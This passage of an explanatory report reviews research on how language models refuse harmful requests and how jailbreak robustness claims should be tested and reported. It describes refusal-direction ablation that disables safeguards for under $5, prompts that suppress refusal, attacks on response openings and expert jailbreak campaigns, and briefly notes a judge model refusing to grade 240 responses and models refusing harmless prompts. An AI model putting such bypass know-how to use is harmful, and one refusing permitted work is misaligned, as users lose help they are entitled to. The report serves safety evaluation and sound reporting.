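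Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and acknowledge that the meaning of the direction is unclear. It could represent "harm", "danger", or something people have no word for. Their results show that one direction can be enough to control refusal, but not that it is the only one, because the procedure picked the best candidate and did not look for others.

### From one direction to a cone

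Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step, instead of subtracting averages. They wanted a direction whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests without affecting its responses to harmless ones, and whose addition makes it refuse harmless requests.

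The new directions had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model normally scored 70.8. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the score to 63.3, while removing the new direction lowered it to 67.9. Some of the damage from "removing refusal" therefore came from an imprecise choice of direction.

They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A cone here is the set of all weighted sums of several perpendicular directions, with no negative weights. In every model they tested, they found cones with up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest samples became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, so a five-dimensional cone contains some directions with only a modest effect.

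A five-dimensional cone of refusal directions doesn't establish that a model has five separate refusal mechanisms, because perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Removing one leaves the amount of the other unchanged only at the point of removal. Later layers combine activations nonlinearly, so a change along one direction in an early layer can alter how strongly another appears afterwards. Wollschläger and colleagues found this when they removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions.

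They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer under study,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x after removing μ, λ)

and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. In other words, removing either direction must not change how strongly the other appears anywhere in those layers.

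Wollschläger and colleagues trained directions to meet this standard as closely as possible and found several that still controlled refusal, though each new one was weaker. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, removing four or more of them together produced more harmful answers than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not have this effect, which suggests that the independent directions capture different parts of the refusal process.

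A search like this could also find directions that control refusal when researchers manipulate them but that the model never uses. To check, the team looked for prompt text that suppresses one of the independent directions. The text they found got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. Prompts can therefore affect this direction, but the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary refusals depend on it. The team also trained all its directions towards the same target responses, so it may have missed mechanisms behind other kinds of refusal.

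### Recognising harm and refusing

The direction found by difference-in-means could represent harm, refusal or a mixture, because the model refuses most of the harmful requests used in the calculation. Researchers also use the name "refusal direction" for different contrasts. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same formula to prompts that the model refused and prompts that it didn't, whether or not they were harmful.

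Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared the activations for these requests with those for typical requests, in the same three models from which they had removed the formatting markers. They made the comparison at the last token of the user's message and at the last token of the markers that follow it.

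| Request | Activations at the end of the message | Activations at the end of the markers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Closer to harmful requests that it refuses | Closer to harmless requests that it answers |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Closer to harmless requests that it answers | Closer to harmful requests that it refuses |

The activations group mainly by harmfulness at the first point and mainly by refusal at the second. This supports the explanation that the models form a refusal only as they process the markers. But the grouping is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the models use either signal.

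Zhao and colleagues tested the causal role of the two directions with a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different answers. They took harmless requests and added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model normally answers "no". When they steered the model along the harmfulness direction, it tended to say "yes", but when they steered it along the refusal direction, it still said "no". A "no" is ambiguous, since it could be a judgement that the request is harmless or simply a refusal. The "yes" is more informative, because a general push towards refusing wouldn't produce it.

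Steering along the harmfulness direction also made the models refuse harmless requests, so the harm signal can lead to a refusal, but it doesn't always. When Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful instructions, the models complied while their internal signal of harm barely changed. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports a similar result in three open-weight models, which often answered harmful requests in languages such as Swahili even though a probe could still detect the harm.

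Under the "represented harm" explanation of the invented test record, the model represents harm and refuses because of it. A probe can support the first part of this explanation but not the second.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. One category covered harmless prompts that models refuse by mistake. For most categories, they used 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. They tested three models, Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen, each with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

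In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a similarity close to 0, so most of these directions are related but clearly distinct.

Joad and colleagues then steered each model along each direction, using 200 test prompts chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. At the reported strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. Rates this close to 100% would look alike even if the directions worked differently, so they are weak evidence of similarity. Tests at lower strengths give better evidence, because refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together in much the same way for each direction.

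The wording of the refusals did differ. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it isn't human, and the direction for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. Other directions produced moral judgements, professional disclaimers or warnings about illegality. A test that records each response only as "refused" or "answered" would not capture these differences.

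The results of ablation varied much more. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that the model refused at first but stopped refusing after the researchers removed a direction.

| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective of the 11 | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Core safety category | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
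| One direction from a mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Adding almost any one of the directions is enough to cause refusals, but removing just one usually prevents few. One reason may be that the directions overlap only partially. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, removing the first leaves √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87%, of the length of the second. Removing the direction from the mixed prompts prevents more refusals, probably because that direction captures more of what the categories share.

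Joad and colleagues also write that removing the core safety direction made refusals collapse on safety-related prompts, while 30% to 50% of refusals remained in the categories unrelated to safety. The low figures for that direction in this table are consistent with this finding only if the combined test set contains few safety-related prompts.

To explain why different directions have similar effects, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation using a few features from a large set. They found a small group of features common to all kinds of refusal and a larger number specific to particular styles or topics. Adding just ten of the features for a category increased refusals in Gemma and Llama, while adding random sets of features had a much weaker effect. They had no suitable autoencoder for Qwen.

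This picture is compatible with the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. A model can have a common core of refusal features and still contain directions that affect refusal separately, and researchers are more likely to find such directions when they search for independence.

### How controls change the result

An intervention can seem to confirm an explanation even when almost any disturbance would have had the same effect. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) gives an unusually clear example. Its only author is an independent researcher, and most of its experiments used open-weight models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, so the numbers need to be confirmed in larger models.

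In the study, an attack on the start of the model's response reduced the number of harmful requests that a small Qwen model refused from 100 out of 100 to three. A probe at the end of the prompt still classified the requests as harmful. Kwon points out that this was inevitable, because the model had processed the prompt before the attack began, and later text can't change earlier activations.

Kwon then tried to restore the refusals by changing activations in the response. Each control tested whether a change unrelated to harm or refusal would restore them just as well.

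| Change during the attack | Refusal rate | Control | Refusal rate with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace activations with the average for harmful requests | 100% | Replace them with the average for harmless requests | 100% |
| Add the harm direction | 48% | Add random directions of the same size | 14% on average |
| Add a harm direction calculated from separate requests | 42% | Add random directions of the same size | 13% on average |
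| Add the average difference between the refusing and the attacked model | 74% | Add random directions of the same size | 0% |

In the first row, activations from harmless requests restored the model's refusals as well as activations from harmful ones did, so the replacement must have interrupted the attack in some general way. Without that control, the result would look like proof that restoring the model's sense of harm restores its refusals.

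Adding only the harm direction has a smaller but more convincing effect. It restored refusals 34 percentage points more often than the random directions did (95% interval, 22 to 46 points). But the 24 random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so at least one restored more refusals than the harm direction did. A study that used only one random direction as a control could have reached the opposite conclusion.

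The last row supports the idea that refusal depends on more than one direction. This difference between the two states includes everything that changes on average when the model goes from complying to refusing, and it worked on requests Kwon had not used to calculate it. The result was similar in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (69%, against 2% for the control).

Another of Kwon's controls changed the interpretation of a result but not its size. A model uses attention to draw on earlier text as it writes. When Kwon cut the attention from the early part of the response back to the attacked opening, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Cutting the same amount of attention to other text gave a refusal rate of 1%. On its own, the rise would suggest that the attack had been suppressing a safety mechanism, which the cut released.

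But Kwon made the same cut in a version of the model without safety training, and harmful content fell there too, from 64% to 25% of responses. It stayed at 64% in the control. That version had no trained refusals to release, so most of the attack's effect seems to come from language models' ordinary tendency to continue existing text. Safety training appears to determine what the model does once that tendency is broken. This fits Qi and colleagues' account of shallow safety training and helps explain why the first few words have so much influence.

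Kwon also withdrew an earlier conclusion that refusal depends on something separate from harm. That conclusion was based on a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between a direction for harm and a direction for refusal in the deeper layers. The prompts came from XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words. The model refused 59% of these, compared with 8% of ordinary harmless prompts, so the supposed refusal direction partly reflected alarming wording. When Kwon compared harmful requests with and without such words, the model refused all of them, and a model with weaker refusals refused 66% of those with the words and 59% of those without.

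Zhao and colleagues also took their refused harmless requests from XSTest, so alarming wording could explain part of the grouping they found at the end of the markers. Their question about harm is less affected, because it compares two interventions on the same requests.

### When many explanations pass the same test

Better controls rule out some explanations, but several may still predict the same results, as can also happen when testing with prompts. Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations of their small networks pass standard causal tests.

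Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tried to explain the network in two ways.

1. **Find the circuit first.** A circuit is a part of the network that produces the right output without the rest. They found 85 perfect circuits. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid readings on average, for a total of 45,543.
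2. **Choose the algorithm first.** They wrote down two sequences of logic gates that compute XOR and looked for neurons that could carry out the steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked that both gave the same output. They found 159 matches with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

Although these explanations pass the same tests, most are incompatible because they differ on which steps the network carries out or where it does so. The median number of explanations from the circuit-first method rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but none of the networks in the size experiment had exactly one circuit explanation.

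These toy networks are very different from language models, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to larger models. But they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear at larger scales should explain why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

One response is to demand more of an explanation than that it be the smallest circuit, since several explanations can be equally simple, and a single extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an alternative. A stricter standard would require an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states, or require experiments showing that the parts it leaves out don't matter. Researchers could also require it to pass several kinds of test. Even then, a unique explanation may be unattainable. In classical mechanics, for example, the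 Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

The other response is that an explanation can be useful without being unique, as long as it predicts what a model will do or lets a developer control the model. Zhao and colleagues, for example, turned their harmfulness signal into a detector that performed about as well as the guardrail Llama Guard 3, or better. The detector is useful whether or not theirs is the only correct account of refusal.

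The right response depends on the claim. The practical view is enough for a developer who wants to detect harmful requests, but the claim that "the model refuses because it recognises harm" rules out other causes and so needs the stricter standard. Even the practical view is demanding, because a probe that works on familiar prompts may not work on new ones. Kwon's probe gave harmful prompts from AdvBench an average score of 0.97 out of 1, but only 0.49 to harmful prompts that were worded differently. Training it on more varied prompts raised its false-alarm rate on harmless questions that sound alarming from 12% to 64%.

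### What an outside tester would need

All the experiments on refusal in this section used open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. An outside tester repeating them on a commercial model would need much more than the ability to send prompts.

| Access | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Comparisons of behaviour, but no probes or interventions |
| Activations at chosen layers and tokens | Probes, and checks of those probes on new prompts |
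| The ability to change activations during a run | Ablation, steering and patching, with their controls |
| A version from before safety training | A test of whether an effect depends on safety training |

The tester would also need the deployed version of the model with its real system prompt and formatting markers, because the prompt and the markers both affected refusals in these studies. Even full access to the model wouldn't let the tester explain refusals that come from a separate guardrail.

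Developers have a good reason to withhold the weights. Arditi and colleagues estimate that their method can disable the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 in computing, so anyone who obtained the weights of a more dangerous model might do the same. A developer could instead run the tester's experiments on its own computers and return the results. The tester would then have to trust that the developer used the deployed version of the model and reported every control experiment.

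An open-weight model is a weak stand-in for a closed one. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to the most advanced commercial models, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more.

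## Writing and checking a robustness claim

Most people who rely on an adversarial test see only a sentence or two about it, such as "the model is robust to jailbreaks". Chouldechova and colleagues would call that an evaluative claim, because it extends the result beyond the test and judges whether the result is good enough. Readers can check the inference and the standard behind the word "robust" only if the writer states them.

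### From a test record to a sentence

A tester can turn a record into a checkable claim in six steps:

1. Divide the record by trial unit. Fixed prompts, campaigns and repeats of one prompt each need their own statement.
2. Fill in the fields in the table below for each unit.
3. Describe what happened, using only the counts.
4. Add the inference, with its interval and the assumption that links the tested attacks to the wider population.
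5. Use a word such as "robust" only if someone set a standard before the test, and state that standard.
6. List the changes that would void the statement.

The table applies the second step to the invented test record and makes up the details that the record has so far left open.

| Field | Fixed prompts | Expert campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| System version and settings | Version 3.2, standard system prompt, temperature 1, guardrail on | The same |
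| Harm category | Help with breaking into computer networks | The same |
| Attack families | Role-play and persuasion, in English text | Any attack that uses English text |
| Access | Ordinary account, responses only | The same |
| Trial unit | One prompt with one response | One campaign |
| Effort | 520 prompts, no retries | Up to 20 hours per expert (the success took 12) |
| Judge | Language model, with a person reading every response | Two security specialists |
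| Counts | 0 of 520 | 1 of 5 |
| 95% bound or interval | At most 0.57% if the prompts are independent, or 1.06% with a correlation of 0.1 within templates | 0.5% to 72% |
| Date | 2–6 November 2026 | 9–20 November 2026 |
| Changes that void the statement | New weights, system prompt, settings or guardrail | The same, or publication of the working prompt |

The type of account matters because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse more for users it has flagged as high risk. An outside tester who sends hundreds of harmful requests may be flagged, and would then be measuring a stricter system than most attackers face.

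The entry for the judge should include how the evaluators handled responses it did not grade. The automated judge that Alotaibi and Ahmed used refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. A second judge graded all 240 and found 167 harmful. Counting the refusals to grade as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

The last field states the conditions under which the result holds. *The Same Zero* (2026) compares defences for AI agents and argues that two systems with a 0% attack success rate can offer different guarantees. One defence uses the platform's records of earlier events to decide what an agent may do. No attack succeeded while the records were intact, but 8.8% succeeded when 10% of the confirmations were forged. The 0% result therefore holds only for systems whose records nobody can forge.

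A statement can also become outdated when the system hasn't changed, for instance if someone publishes the expert's working prompt.

### Rewriting "the model is robust to jailbreaks"

With those details, the invented record supports four separate statements:

- Version 3.2, with its guardrail on, gave no harmful answer to 520 English prompts built from 26 role-play and persuasion templates. For new prompts from the same source, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57% if the prompts are independent, or 1.06% if the correlation within templates is 0.1.
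- One of five experts got past the system's refusals within 20 hours. If other attackers resemble these experts, the chance that a campaign succeeds is between 0.5% and 72%. The testers did not run a positive control.
- The expert's prompt worked again in 18 of 20 new tries (95% interval, 68% to 99%). The testers have not tried the technique on other requests.
- The guardrail blocked 410 of the 520 fixed prompts, and the model declined the other 110. In one rerun without the guardrail, the model answered 30. These results do not show why the model refused the rest.

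A press release has no room for all this, but it could say, "The system refused 520 prompts based on familiar templates, but one of five experts found a prompt that then worked 18 times in 20." This omits the intervals but still reports the failure. Reporting only the 520 refusals would be accurate but would mislead most readers.

None of the statements uses the word "robust", because the testers had set no standard for it. If the standard had been a failure rate below 1% on template prompts, the system would have passed assuming independent prompts and narrowly failed assuming a correlation of 0.1. If the standard had required that no expert succeed within 40 hours, the system would have failed.

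AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, treats this choice as the main obstacle to using safeguard evaluations in decisions, and asks which metrics developers should use to measure safeguards and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk. With several collaborators, it has published an example of a safety case, which it presents as one possible approach. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's safeguards reduce the risk of misuse enough to justify deployment. It has an advantage over a bare test result because readers can disagree with a particular step, for instance by accepting the measured effort but rejecting the threshold.

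### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting a null result, which a developer would complete for each model and category of harm. The table groups the main fields and fills them in for the 520 fixed prompts, using 1% as the worrying failure rate and 0.5% as the acceptable one.

| Fields | What they tell the reader | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Trial unit, trials, successes, responses per prompt | Whether both parts of the fraction count the same thing | Prompts; 520; 0; 1 |
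| Correlation and effective sample size | How much the prompts repeat each other | 0.1 (assumed); about 179 |
| Exact and adjusted upper bounds | Which failure rates remain plausible | 0.57%; 1.06% |
| Smallest difference of interest, and power | Whether the test could detect an improvement over another system | 1% against 0.5%; 23% |
| Evidentiary threshold | How far the odds of the worrying rate must fall before release | A hundredfold |
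| Likelihood ratio | How far the odds did fall | 14-fold if independent; about fourfold with the correlation |
| Coverage | How the test prompts compare with real use, and what rewordings and new attack families do | Not measured |

A hundredfold is the drop that a cautious regulator might require. The invented test doesn't reach it under either assumption about correlation.

Another field is for the strongest claim the test supports. At a worrying rate of 1%, 520 independent prompts support a claim of a tenfold drop in the odds, which Kaur considers stronger than any claim in current system cards. With a correlation of 0.1, the same record supports a claim of only a twofold drop, the weakest on the list apart from the upper bound.

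The template's formula for the effective sample size has a notational slip that could hide this difference. The template defines m as the number of responses per prompt, but elsewhere in the paper m is the number of related prompts in a cluster. A tester who took one response per prompt would enter m = 1 and get an effective sample size of 520, however similar the prompts were. For the invented record, m should be 20, the number of variants per prompt template.

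The template also has no fields for the system's settings, its guardrails, the judge's error rates or the date, so a developer could complete it and still leave readers unsure what the test measured. Completing it may also take more work than Kaur suggests. The paper says developers already have all the necessary data, but it also describes the success rate against acceptable systems as hard to estimate.

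The nine developer documents that Kaur reviewed date from 2023 to May 2025 and cover GPT-4, GPT-4o, three generations of Claude, two of Gemini and two of Llama. Only the harm rate for Claude 2 appears to have exact counts, and none of the documents reported how strongly outcomes for related prompts or responses were correlated.

Readers can't calculate an interval without the counts. A 2% failure rate could mean 1 failure in 50 trials, with a 95% interval of 0.05% to 10.6%, or 100 in 5,000, with an interval of 1.6% to 2.4%. Kaur calls the review preliminary, gives no results for individual documents and promises a fuller audit. The review also predates the system cards of 2026, some of which do report intervals.

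### How current documents word their results

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol". It cites offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing as evidence, but gives no counts or intervals. Readers can't tell whether "significantly" means statistically significant or just much better.

Other documents about the same model are more specific. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's failure rate was therefore 8.5%, about a fifth of Sol's 41%.

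The system card also specifies that the jailbreak tests covered only the main model, without the classifiers and other safeguards used in production. For the static test, attacker models wrote prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity harms, and the results have 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI warns that the refusal rates don't represent ordinary use. Judged by the procedure above, the system card is much better than the overview.

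The comparison with older models has a weakness that confidence intervals can't show. The attacker models had instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says that lower refusal rates for those models were therefore expected. Suppose that two equally robust models each fail on 10% of a large pool of attacks, and that their failures are independent. If the testers keep only the attacks that beat the older model, it will refuse none of them, while the newer model will refuse 90%.

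OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the older models refused some of the prompts. Half the prompts also came from an attacker model that had not contributed to Astra's training, which helps show that Astra didn't just learn to resist familiar attackers. But this doesn't correct for attacks aimed at earlier models. A fairer comparison would give attackers the same time against each model.

The multi-turn test comes closer to this because its attackers respond to the model they face. With a budget of n attempts, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. These attackers also differed from those used in training, and OpenAI is suitably cautious in calling the improvement "promising evidence" that the robustness generalises.

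The card is less consistent about causes. OpenAI says it believes the high refusal rates on the static test reflect its robustness training. After the multi-turn results, it states as fact that improvements in this training helped make Astra its most robust model. This is plausible, but Astra also differs from its predecessor in its pre-training data and other parts of its training. Testing the claim would require a version of Astra that lacked only the new robustness training.

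Developers can improve such wording after publication. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card's alignment section that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Later in September it corrected some health benchmark results because of a setup error. Anyone who cites a system card should therefore give the date of the version they used.

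The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, says that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". This claim is about the model's own conduct rather than jailbreaks, but it has the same form as a null result. A better wording would be "We observed no new concerning properties in these evaluations", which does not suggest that none exist. The summary's wording on Fable 5 is better because it says that Anthropic "assessed" the model's alignment risk as very low, which makes clear that this is the company's judgement.

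### Better scores and safer systems

Even a correctly measured improvement in refusal rates may not make a deployed system safer. In the invented record, the model alone refuses 490 of the 520 fixed prompts, and the guardrail blocks the 30 it answers. Retraining the model to refuse those 30 would raise its refusal rate from 94% to 100%, but the complete system's result on these prompts would stay the same.

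The harm that an answer can do also changes from one model to the next. A simple model of the total is:

expected harm = number of attempts × success rate × average harm per success

Reducing the failure rate from GPT-5.6 Sol's 41% to Astra's 8.5% would cut expected harm nearly fivefold if the other two terms stayed the same. But Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has classed as having "Critical" cybersecurity capability. If, for illustration, each success did ten times as much harm, the expected harm per attempt would roughly double, though OpenAI's other safeguards would reduce the success rate in practice. A refusal rate measures only one of the three terms, so it can't show on its own whether expected harm has risen or fallen.

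Many benchmarks ignore differences in severity. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or a fail. A pass-or-fail score gives the same weight to an answer anyone could find in a library as to one that helps an attacker do something new. Yu and colleagues also criticise treating refusal rates as measures of real-world outcomes.

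A developer can also improve a safety score by making the system less useful. *The Same Zero* describes a defence in which a language model decides how much to trust the text in an agent's memory. In its permissive mode, 98.4% of attacks succeeded, while its strict mode blocked every harmless action. A claim about refusals should therefore include the refusal rate for harmless requests, measured with the same settings as the attack tests.

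### Common overstatements

| Common wording | Missing evidence | Corrected wording |
|---|---|---|
| "No one can jailbreak the system" | No finite test could provide it | "None of 12 experts found a jailbreak in 40 hours each. The same team broke our control system in 9 of 10 campaigns." |
| "Thousands of hours of testing found no universal jailbreak" | The number of testers, the length of the longest campaign and a positive control | "Sixty people spent 3,000 hours in total, and the longest campaign took 90 hours." |
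| "The attack was patched" | Tests with variants, tests by attackers who know about the fix, and the effect on harmless requests | "The new classifier blocks 196 of 200 variants of this attack and 12 of 400 harmless requests. No one has yet tried to get around it." |
| "Our guardrail stopped 79% of attacks" | What the model would have done without the guardrail | "The guardrail blocked 410 of 520 prompts. Without it, the model answered 30." |
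| "The new version is five times as robust" | Equal effort against both versions, with the same judge | "On attacks written for the old version, the failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%." |
| "Refusal training works because the model understands harm" | A comparison without the training, and experiments that change the internal signal of harm, with controls | "After refusal training, harmful answers to these prompts fell from 60% to 2%. We have not tested why." |
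| "This jailbreak makes the model dangerous" | Tests on other requests, and a comparison with existing tools | "This prompt got working code for one known flaw, which two weaker models could also write." |

The two OpenAI failure rates in the corrected wording are real. The guardrail counts come from the invented record, and the remaining figures are also invented. The corrected sentence about versions assumes that attackers wrote the whole cybersecurity set for the older model, as they did for the static test in the system card.

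"Patched" is especially easy to misuse because it comes from ordinary software, where a developer can sometimes correct the exact line of code that caused a flaw. After a jailbreak, the model's developer usually adds a filter or more training, which may stop the reported prompt while close variants still work. OpenAI retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which can show that old attacks no longer work, but only a new search can show how hard it is to find another.

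The sentence about understanding harm combines a claim that refusal training works with a claim about why it works. Comparing the model with and without that training can establish only the first claim.

### What developers can disclose

One objection to all this detail is that it would help attackers. They could use a working prompt immediately, and a list of blocked prompts would show them what to avoid. Knowing that a test covered only English would encourage some attackers to try other languages.

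Most fields in a claim carry little of this risk, because an attacker gains almost nothing from the number of trials, the trial unit, the interval, the judge's error rates or the date. Naming the languages and attack families that a test left out is riskier, but developers should usually still do it. An attacker can try another language in minutes anyway, and a reader who doesn't know about the gap will apply the result too widely.

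Deciding whether to publish the prompts and responses is harder. Alotaibi and Ahmed released their adversarial prompts because other researchers couldn't audit the results without them. They tested small, older models, so the release probably did little to help anyone attack a current commercial system. A developer with a working jailbreak for a much more capable model has a better reason to keep it private.

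*DACE* (2026), a paper on training models to resist attacks, releases only part of its attack material. The researchers keep the weights of their attacker model private and publish an archive of adversarial prompts without the operational details. Anyone who wants the full archive must agree not to misuse it. Outsiders can see from the public version what kinds of attack the researchers used, but they may not be able to check the judge's verdicts if the missing details are what made a response harmful. The agreement protects the full archive only as far as the researchers can check who is asking and enforce the terms.

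A developer could divide the material from a test of a commercial system in a similar way:

| Material | For the public | For independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, intervals, dates and the judge's error rates | All | All |
| Prompts and responses | Attack families, languages and a few harmless examples | The complete record in order, including failed calls and retries |
| Working jailbreaks | That they exist, how severe they are and whether the developer has blocked them | The full text, on secure computers |
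| Component logs | Totals for each component | Every verdict and threshold |
| The system | Its version and settings | The tested version, with guardrails that reviewers can switch off |

Reviewers also need to know that the developer hasn't removed inconvenient results. Before the review, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record. The hash doesn't reveal the prompts, but it lets reviewers confirm that they received the same record. It can't show that the record was complete when the developer hashed it, so reviewers should also compare the record with the system's usage logs.

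Reviewers can then check the judge by reading responses themselves. If a reviewer reads 100 of the 520 responses, chosen at random, and finds no successful attacks that the judge missed, the full set could still contain as many as 13, at 95% confidence. For a test this small, reading all 520 is a better use of time. Reviewers should also write some prompts of their own, since the developer's record can't show how the system responds to attacks the developer didn't think of.

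Kaur wants independent reviewers to assess a test's design as well as its results, including whether it has enough trials and covers the right attacks for the intended claim. Reviewing the design is most useful before testing starts, when the developer can still add a positive control, record what each component does or recruit more experts.
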